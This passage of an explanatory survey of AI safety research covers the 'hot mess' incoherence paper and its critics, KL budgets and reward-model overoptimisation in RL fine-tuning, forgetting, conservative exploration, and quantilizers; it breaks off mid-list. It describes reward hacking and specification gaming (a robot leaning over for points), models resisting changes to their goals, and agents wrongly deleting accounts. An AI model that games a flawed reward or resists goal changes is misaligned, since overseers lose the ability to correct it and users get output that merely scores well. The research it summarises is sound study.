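The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed faults in real software (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions, such as whether they would resist changes to their goals. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Open-ended safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

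When the researchers grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning or its number of actions, error-incoherence rose with length. Difficulty could explain this, since models tend to reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both.

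This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the scatter. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer on an attempt because it is already uncertain or has gone wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short argument may make only one or two options seem plausible, while a longer one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

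Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. The fall on easy questions may be because larger models make fewer careless mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are consistent.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias again fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at heading for the right point than at following a steady path to it.

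The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent by the first group tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. The survey is much weaker evidence than the experiments because it measures impressions, and people may have judged a company's coherence very differently from a chatbot's.

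### Would future failures look like accidents?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. Such an AI would still be dangerous, but developers would need different precautions.

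In the best-known criticism, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests confused behaviour, while the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent though it rarely fails, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The table above supports this objection, since error-incoherence can rise simply because a model improves.

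RobertM also argues that the results on model size tend to count against the paper's emphasis on larger models being less coherent. In most of the experiments with language models, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For example, as Gemma 3 models got larger, their error-incoherence on one benchmark fell for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest.

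In replies to RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another apologised for the quality of the blog post but defended the paper, pointing out that error-incoherence rose with capability in both the small-network experiment and the survey. This researcher considered the link with task length much firmer than the link with size. The revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent", which is fair and makes the finding about task length the paper's main contribution.

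These tests give weaker support for conclusions about the goals of future AI. A small model may consistently miss a target because it lacks the ability to reach it. RobertM points out that this is different from aiming at another target, but both count as bias. Most of the tests also had a correct answer that the models had good reason to give, so those tests can't show how often a model with a harmful goal would pursue it. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to become dominant as models grow more capable if developers reward the wrong behaviour.

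The paper also argues that consistent pursuit of a goal is hard to produce, because only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems (systems that change over time by fixed rules) optimise anything. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training routinely produces. The researcher defending the paper accepts this, but says the paper's point is that every useful property takes work to produce, including pursuit of the right goal. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect inconsistent behaviour more than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

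The same researcher argues that high variance would offer some protection if it meant that many copies of an AI were unlikely to work towards the same harmful end. But the experiments compared separate attempts and did not measure whether the errors within one attempt were consistent with each other. Suppose a support agent clearing a backlog of refund requests approves them all on one run and refuses them all on another. Its errors would show high variance between runs, even though it followed a single wrong plan throughout each one.

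## How can a budget limit how far training moves a model?

Fine-tuning on one task can narrow a model's outputs and damage its other skills. Developers can reduce both effects with a deviation budget, which restricts how far training may move the policy. The budget's effect depends on which earlier policy they measure the distance from and which inputs they measure it on.

### Total distance and distance per update

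The most familiar budget is the KL penalty in RL, which subtracts β times the tuned policy's divergence from the reference model from the reward. The penalty limits the total distance but doesn't cap it, because a large enough reward outweighs any penalty. For example, if a reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and β is 1, the ideal tuned policy solves the problem 23% of the time and is 0.07 nats from the reference. If the developer multiplies every reward by ten and keeps β at 1, the ideal policy solves the problem 99.96% of the time and is 2.30 nats from the reference.

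A hard KL limit caps the total distance that training can move a model. With a limit of 0.07 nats, the best possible success rate is 23%, whatever the scale of the rewards. Every such limit has a matching penalty weight that leads to the same ideal policy, but developers don't know that weight in advance, and it changes whenever the rewards do.

Other methods limit each update instead, measuring from the policy just before it. They do this because RL judges a new policy using outputs from the old one, and this estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies move apart. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that the new policy's true performance is at least

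L − C × D,

where L is the estimate from the old policy's data and D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies on any input. C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the size of the largest advantage and γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. An update that raises L − C × D above the old policy's performance must therefore be an improvement.

The guarantee covers only very small updates, so it is impractical to use directly. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, C is 39,600, and an update with an estimated gain of 0.1 is guaranteed to help only if D is below 0.0000025 nats. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, known as a trust region. They also limited the average divergence over inputs instead of the largest, because no one can check every input. In their experiments, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum,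 but the proof does not cover the resulting method, TRPO. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models and notes that the guarantee holds for either direction of the KL divergence.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is simpler and uses clipping, which limits how far each sample can push a token's probability. GRPO later adopted the same rule. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic limit on the change between successive policies. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show that clipping affects training exactly as a KL penalty would if it had a different weight for each sample and switched on abruptly at the clipping boundary. Past that boundary, the sample stops pushing the token's probability, but nothing pulls the probability back, and updates from other samples can still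 move it further.

Clipping doesn't cap the KL divergence of an update either. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that the divergence of the old policy from the new one can be infinite, because a likely token can rise to a probability of 1 without reaching the clipping limit. The original PPO paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also tested a KL penalty with a target divergence for each update. The penalty's weight, β, is halved after an update if the divergence was below two-thirds of the target and doubled if it was above 1.5 times the target. The penalty did worse than clipping in the paper's experiments.

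A limit on each update controls how fast a model changes but doesn't cap the total change. If every update pushes the policy in the same direction, the square roots of the KL divergences roughly add, so 100 updates of 0.01 nats each could take it about 100 nats from its starting point, rather than the 1 nat given by adding the divergences directly.

| Method | Measures from | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
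| KL penalty | Reference model | Total distance, but more reward can justify more distance |
| Hard KL limit | Reference model | Total distance |
| TRPO | Policy before the update | Average KL divergence of one update |
| PPO clipping | Policy that wrote the current batch | How far a sample can push one token's probability |

Developers often combine two of these methods. GRPO, for example, can use clipping to keep each update small and a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model.

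### Why more training can lower the true reward

When scores come from a reward model, training improves the outputs until the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, and moving it further makes them worse. This happens because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough training the model will learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for many human ratings. They replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the score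 from the large one, which stood for the true reward, rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward overoptimisation.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it changes the probabilities of the replies that users see, and the KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward from best-of-n followed the curve

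R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes between 147 and 148 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

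Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. In the example, halving b would move the peak to 16 nats and double its height. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples, so few people would go past it by accident.

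Overshooting is much easier with RL. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The true reward from RL also followed a different curve, d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). RL used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement. A budget of 4 nats therefore allows different amounts of improvement under the two methods, so developers can't carry a good value over from one to the other.

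Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimisation produces replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves and vary equally. On average, half of any increase in the score is then real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never drop.

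A KL penalty did not solve this problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the score and the true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and most of their RL runs used no penalty.

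Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs should help more, because its training data would then include outputs like the ones it scores. If k reward models are used in turn, each for an equal part of the distance, the formula predicts an extra reward of b × d × ln k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak reward from RL is 1.36, and replacing the reward model once, halfway to the peak, would add 0.94. The researchers derived this prediction from the curve and didn't test it.

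*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The RL curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic fit. However, true quality was judged by GPT-4, which may have had biases of its own. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

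The best-of-n formula also assumes that the n replies never tie. If a model has only two possible replies, each with probability 0.5, choosing the better one can move the policy by at most 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula therefore overstates the distance for a model whose replies fine-tuning has already made less varied.

When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit, so this reason for limiting how far training moves the model is weaker. However, faulty tests can still reward bad code, and even a perfect maths checker does not protect the model's other skills.

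### Does distance explain forgetting?

A budget might also limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it trains on new ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured only on the new task, predicts how much it will forget. If they are right, developers could monitor forgetting without testing every old skill, which is impractical when a model has thousands.

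They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured forgetting in the language models with six tests unrelated to the new tasks, covering areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that SFT and RL could reach. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss of old skills. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of the old skills, most of all after training on maths. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit budget can't have prevented the forgetting.

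To find out why, the researchers set up a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to label pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The network answered the second task with a digit, and any digit of the right parity was correct, so a picture of a 4 could be answered with 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labelling clothing.

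Many different policies are perfectly accurate on this task. Before the extra training, the network had learned from labels spread uniformly over the correct digits. One version of SFT then trained it to answer 0 for every even digit. Moving from a uniform spread over five digits to a single digit puts the tuned policy 1.61 nats from the original without making any answer more correct. RL rewarded all five answers equally, so the reward did not favour this shift.

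Across hundreds of runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence of the original policy from the tuned one. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but other causes of forgetting could also explain it.

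Their best evidence is an experiment that deliberately changed the distance. For the digit task, they could calculate which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the original, and they used it to produce labels for SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting, at least in this small network. They couldn't repeat the test on a language model, because nobody can calculate the closest good policy for a task like writing solutions to maths problems.

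They also have a theoretical explanation for why RL moves a model so little. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the policies that are always right, this one is closest to the original. Repeated RL updates lead to the closest perfect policy under certain mathematical assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. Real training can depart from this ideal, as it did when GX-Chen and colleagues' models settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

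### RL without a penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they doubt that KL divergence fully explains the difference. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number game Countdown. For SFT, the example answers came from a larger Llama model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

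| Trained on | Gain on that task, SFT | Loss on other tasks, SFT | Gain on that task, RL | Loss on other tasks, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The damage extended to ordinary conversation. On a test that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the original model won 41.6% of the time. After SFT on Countdown it won 0.0%, and after RL on Countdown it won 42.0%.

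Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference to gains or losses, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm, without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude by elimination that RL preserves old skills mainly because it trains on on-policy data.

They tested this by making SFT more on-policy. SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. This takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

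A penalty on distance would have little effect if on-policy training already keeps a model close to its starting point, so the weak effect doesn't show that distance is unimportant. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is better evidence against *RL's Razor*. It was only 0.52 across these experiments, which means a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own general-knowledge answers, but moved 34.9 nats and lost only 0.9 points after RL on Countdown.

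Distances are not fully comparable across tasks, because longer answers have more tokens on which two policies can differ. The researchers also estimated each distance from only 100 examples. Within a single task, RL always moved the model less and caused less forgetting than either version of SFT. But between the two versions of SFT, the one that moved the model further did not always cause more forgetting. On general knowledge, the small Llama model moved further when trained on the larger model's answers than on its own (48.4 nats against 39.3), yet forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6). KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it is not precise enough to measure how much a model has forgotten.

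On-policy data doesn't always help either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Whether the student or another model wrote the texts made no consistent difference to forgetting. The learning rate mattered most. When training minimised the teacher's divergence from the student, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting and kept about the same accuracy on the new task. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate in SFT also reduced forgetting, but it stopped the model from reaching the same accuracy.

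These findings could both be true. In distillation, the student is trained to match the same teacher regardless of who writes the texts, so the choice of writer may not change the final policy. RL and SFT usually train the model towards different policies. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes a related argument about self-distillation, where a version of the model acts as its own teacher. If the teacher tends to give different correct answers than the original model does, the student moves further than necessary, even when it trains on its own outputs. The argument assumes that KL and forgetting are linked, so it isn't new evidence for the link.

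### Distance on which inputs?

Forgetting happens on the old task's inputs, though it is convenient to measure how far training moves the model on the new task's inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on text from the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a simple version of this limit. If each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy can fall by at most the square root of half the KL divergence over whole answers. If that divergence is 0.02 nats on old maths problems, the model can have lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on them. A divergence of 0.02 nats on customer complaints would not limit the loss of accuracy on maths, because the same change in the weights could have a tiny effect on answers to complaints and a large one on answers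 to maths problems.

Limiting how far the model moves on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' inputs are similar enough. This is compatible with the good fit in *RL's Razor*, because changes on old and new inputs may usually grow together even though they don't have to. For the firmer guarantee, developers need to keep some of the old inputs and compare the original and updated policies on them during training. This takes extra computing and may be impossible if someone else trained the original model.

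### Choosing a limit

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the distance at which fine-tuning starts to do serious damage. They trained a Mistral model and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, varying the learning rate and length of training. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved further from their state before the maths fine-tuning. At a distance of about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all of them, so the researchers used 0.3 as their main budget.

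This limit is much looser than it may appear. Over a 200-token reply, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, whereas the best-of-n sampling example peaked at 4 nats for a whole reply. The models also broke down at 0.3 nats per token, and their safety had been falling before that. This threshold comes from fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, so it may be different for another task.

Sabbaghi and colleagues train the original model so that its reward would stay high under the most damaging change that later fine-tuning could make within the budget. They don't restrict the fine-tuning itself, because whoever does it may ignore the restriction. Suppose a model behaves safely in 90% of its replies to a certain request. A later change of 0.3 nats over the whole reply could cut this to 61%. A model whose possible replies were all safe would stay completely safe, since changing their relative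 probabilities can't produce an unsafe one.

In practice, the method gives extra weight to low-reward replies during RL, and it needs no more compute than GRPO. The resulting models kept more of their safety training after later fine-tuning. In a separate test, models trained on maths and then on programming kept 22% higher accuracy on maths with this method than with GRPO. The protection covers only changes within the budget, so a determined user could still fine-tune the model beyond it.

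A fixed limit can also stop useful learning if the best policy is far from the reference. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, propose a limit that moves with the model:

1. The model in training writes an answer.
2. The reference model sees the question and the answer, and corrects any faults while changing as little as possible.
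3. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward, training also pushes the model to imitate it. Otherwise, the correction has no effect.

The method barely restrains the model when an answer is already good. If the model starts to write nonsense, the corrections pull it back towards coherent text, but not towards its original way of answering.

Ma and colleagues compared the moving limit with two alternatives on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With an ordinary KL penalty, the divergence and the reward both levelled off early. With no restraint, the reward rose for a while and then collapsed. With the moving limit, both the reward and the divergence kept rising. In a second experiment, they added the method to DAPO, the variant of GRPO with asymmetric clipping, and trained a small Qwen programming model. Its scores on four programming tests were on average 30.8% higher, in relative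 terms, than with DAPO alone.

These results show that a model can move a long way without its outputs breaking down, but they don't show that it keeps its other skills. All four tests measured programming, the skill the model was being trained on. The KL penalty in ProRL doesn't limit how far the model moves in total, because it keeps the model near a recent version of itself.

### What an average budget misses

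Even a small budget leaves room for a large change in something rare. Suppose a support agent wrongly deletes a customer's account in response to one request in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The error has become 10,000 times as common, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, or 0.01 nats in the other direction. Over a million requests, the agent would go from deleting about one account by mistake to deleting about 10,000. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

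Averaging over inputs hides even more. If the agent begins to delete the account every time it receives a certain kind of request, the divergence on those requests is 13.8 nats, but if they make up only one request in 1,000, the average is 0.014 nats. Sabbaghi and colleagues deliberately use such an average so that later fine-tuning can change a model a great deal on the task it is meant to learn. TRPO's original limit would have prevented the change in account deletion here, because it limited the divergence on every input. It would have prevented the change in the first example only if it had been set below about 0.01 nats, because TRPO measures the divergence of the old policy from the new one.

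Direct tests can find some of the changes that a KL budget misses. If the model made a deletion in 1% of requests, 500 test requests would have a 99% chance of revealing the fault. But if training raised the rate only to 0.01%, the divergence would be 0.0004 nats and the same tests would have a 5% chance of finding it.

A budget tight enough to exclude such changes would also exclude many of the improvements RL is meant to produce. Raising the probability of a correct proof from one in a million to one in a hundred uses the same 0.08 nats as the account deletions, and it could be what a developer wants. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, not on whether the behaviour is useful or dangerous. To rule out the deletions and keep the proof, the developer has to restrict the action itself, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes an account.

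## How can exploration be limited while a model is acting?

A tuned model still has to choose between familiar and untried actions every time someone uses it. Suppose a shop's support agent has a standard reply to complaints that works fairly well, and a new reply might work better. The shop will only find out if the agent tries the new reply, but sending it to every customer at once could be expensive if it works badly. Several methods let a model experiment while limiting the harm this can do.

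### Earning the right to experiment

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a bandit problem in which one option is a default with a known average reward. After every round, the player's total reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then. Their example is a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, so α is 0.1.

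If the default earns $1 a round and α = 0.1, the required total rises by 90 cents a round. Each default round therefore adds 10 cents to a budget for experiments, and an experiment that earns nothing takes 90 cents out of it. Nine default rounds pay for one such experiment, leaving the player with $9 after ten rounds, exactly the minimum. An experiment that earns 60 cents takes only 30 cents out of the budget, and one that earns 95 cents adds 5 cents. With α = 0.01, an experiment that earns nothing would take 99 default rounds to pay for.

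The player doesn't know in advance what an experiment will earn, so the algorithm uses estimates:

1. For each option, it calculates a range of plausible average rewards from the results so far.
2. It picks the option whose range has the highest top end.
3. It works out what the budget would be if every experiment, including the proposed one, were worth only the bottom of its range.
4. If the budget would not fall below zero, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the default.

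The algorithm uses the top of each option's estimated reward range to choose which option to try, and the bottom to check whether the trial fits within the budget. It counts an untried option as earning nothing, so it must play nine default rounds before its first experiment. If an option then does well, the bottom of its range rises, which restores part of the budget used by its earlier trials.

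This caution adds little to the player's losses in the long run. Without the limit, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best option grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The limit adds a loss proportional to 1/α that hardly grows with time. Four times as many rounds would about double the ordinary loss but barely change the added one. A simpler method, which uses only the default until the budget could cover all later exploration, multiplies the ordinary loss instead of adding to it. In simulations with α = 0.1, the better algorithm eventually did almost as well as one with no limit.

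The guarantee concerns average rewards, so an unlucky run can still take the actual total below the minimum. It holds with a high probability, such as 99%, which the user chooses. Wu and colleagues show that the player can learn the default's average reward along the way with little extra loss of reward, but the guarantee requires that average to stay the same. If customers tired of the standard reply and its average fell to 50 cents, each default round would leave the shop 40 cents further below the required total, while the algorithm recorded a gain of 10 cents.

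More seriously, the guarantee assumes that no option earns less than zero on average, so an experiment can at worst waste a round. If an experiment lost the shop $500, the guarantee would require 5,009 default rounds beforehand, but the algorithm would allow the experiment after nine.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to a default policy that chooses different actions in different situations. For example, a shop could compare its agent with staff who apologise for late parcels and replace broken ones.

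### When going back to the default doesn't help

In a bandit problem, the choice made in one round doesn't affect the next, so the default action always earns its usual reward. But an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. If a blunt experimental reply makes a customer close their account, later using the standard apology can't earn any reward from that customer.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) adapted the rule to this case by comparing the expected total reward of the policies the agent has used with what the default policy would have earned from the beginning. An experiment may leave the agent in a state the default policy would never have reached, so returning to the default may not rebuild the budget straight away. The agent must therefore be more cautious than a bandit player with the same α.

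They also considered requiring that the agent's actual rewards never fall too far below the default's. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best possible policy may earn low rewards for a while by chance.

Their algorithm meets the expected-reward condition with high probability and still learns efficiently, but only if the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows. This assumption is reasonable for a game that restarts or a website that can go back to its old design, but false for an agent that can delete the only copy of a file or send a customer's address to a stranger. A budget based on past reward is the wrong kind of protection against such actions, because no amount of reward can undo them.

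### Limits on average cost

A company may also want to limit harms unrelated to revenue, such as privacy breaches. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of situations in which each action earns a reward and affects what comes next. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each action a separate cost. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a cap, so an agent can't make up for privacy breaches with higher sales.

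But a cap on average cost can permit rare disasters. Suppose the cap is $1 per request. One agent wastes $1 on every request. Another costs nothing on 99,999 requests out of 100,000 and $100,000 on the remaining one. Both meet the cap. In a trial of 1,000 requests, the second agent would have a 99% chance of costing nothing, so it would look much better. A cap on the average cost of the worst 1% of requests would distinguish them, since that average is $1 for the first agent and $100 for the second.

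The best policy under a cap on average harm may be to take a dangerous action on purpose some of the time. Suppose a careful way of handling a request earns 4 points and causes no harm, while a fast way earns 10 points and causes 5 points of harm. If average harm is capped at 1 point per request, the agent earns the most by handling 20% of requests the fast way. This tradeoff is acceptable if the harm is a short delay, but not if it is a leak of medical records.

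Companies need to know how much freedom a new policy can have before its average harm exceeds a set limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from records of a policy already known to be safe. Suppose a safe medical chatbot gave 100 detailed answers, 5 of them with mistakes, and 900 short answers, 9 of them with mistakes. A new policy would give detailed answers 60% of the time instead of 10%, so each mistake in a detailed answer counts six times. Short answers would fall from 90% to 40%, so each mistake in a short answer counts 0.44 times. The estimated error rate for the new policy is therefore 3.4%. If the company's limit is 2%, the new policy can give detailed answers at most 25% of the time.

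If a company estimates the risk of many policies and chooses the boldest one that looks safe, it will tend to choose one whose risk the data understated. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by starting from the safe policy and allowing larger departures from it only while every policy along the way meets the risk limit, with an extra margin because the data are limited. The software then keeps the new policy within the allowed departure by rejecting some of its outputs. This doesn't require retraining the model, so the company can change the limit later.

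In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit made the results safer and also improved them, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. So limiting exploration doesn't always slow learning, at least where many untried options are useless. However, the method still controls only average harm, and it assumes that the world responds to an action as it did when the safe policy was in use. The safe policy's records also contain no information about actions it never took.

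### Quantilizers limit each action

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, which limits each action separately. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those experienced staff would take, and ranks them by how well they are expected to achieve the goal. It then chooses at random from the best fraction q of the distribution.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution consists of 10,000 replies by staff, all equally likely. The quantilizer picks one of the 100 highest-scoring replies at random. Suppose also that the top reply scores well only because it promises something the shop can't deliver. An agent that maximised the score would send that reply every time, while the quantilizer would send it 1% of the time.

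Each action that remains becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. With q = 0.01, no action can become more than 100 times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. This holds even if the company doesn't know the costs, as long as they are never negative. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. The software can only choose an output it has drawn, so taking the best of 100 samples can't make any output more than 100 times as likely.

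Suppose staff wrongly delete a customer's account once in a million requests. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise this rate to one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of the same size would allow far more deletions, because it limits only an average.

| Limit | Highest possible rate of wrong deletions |
|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.01% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
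| Average cost of at most $1, with each deletion costing $1,000 | 0.1% |
| The same cost limit, but nobody thought to count deletions as a cost | 100% |

KL divergence lets a policy concentrate a large change on one action, as in the account-deletion example in the previous section. A quantilizer prevents this even when nobody foresaw the harm, which is its main advantage over a cost limit. If the company foresees the harm, it can also set a stricter cost limit than the one in the table.

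### Objections to quantilizers

A factor of 100 is a weak guarantee unless the trusted distribution is already very safe. If staff cause an average of 50 cents of damage per request, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause an average of $50. Raising q to 0.5 would lower the limit to $1, but the agent would then choose at random from the better half of what staff do and hardly improve on them.

Quantilizers also have difficulty with unfamiliar problems, because the bound limits useful rare actions as much as harmful ones. If staff would choose the right response to a new kind of fault once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million. An agent can therefore be safe by this standard and still respond rigidly when the situation changes.

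The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, and staff take each independently once in 1,000 times, so they would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01, the probability of each action could rise to 10%, and that of the disaster to 1%, which is 10,000 times the original rate. Quantilizing complete plans would limit the increase to 100 times, but the agent would have to rank whole sequences of actions, which is much harder. MIRI acknowledges this weakness, and also that the method depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution.

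Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple control tasks and games. In each, the agent received a flawed score in place of the real goal. For example, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the points leaned over and fell. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

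Quantilizers did better on the real goal than the score-maximising agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. This may be partly because a small q leaves few demonstrations to imitate. The best 1% of demonstrations was about 38 runs for the robot but only about four for a pinball game.

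Carey also found that quantilizers have a better theoretical guarantee than plain imitation only when there is a limit to how far the score can underrate an action. The pinball game was the only task with such a limit, yet quantilizers did best with the robot, so the guarantee did not predict where the method would work. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers. These are small tests on old systems, and they provide little evidence about language-model agents.

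### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

Limits on each output are practical for language models if a company mainly wants to keep a chatbot on one subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use as a guide a second, smaller model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and is never given the user's message.

1. The main model writes a reply.
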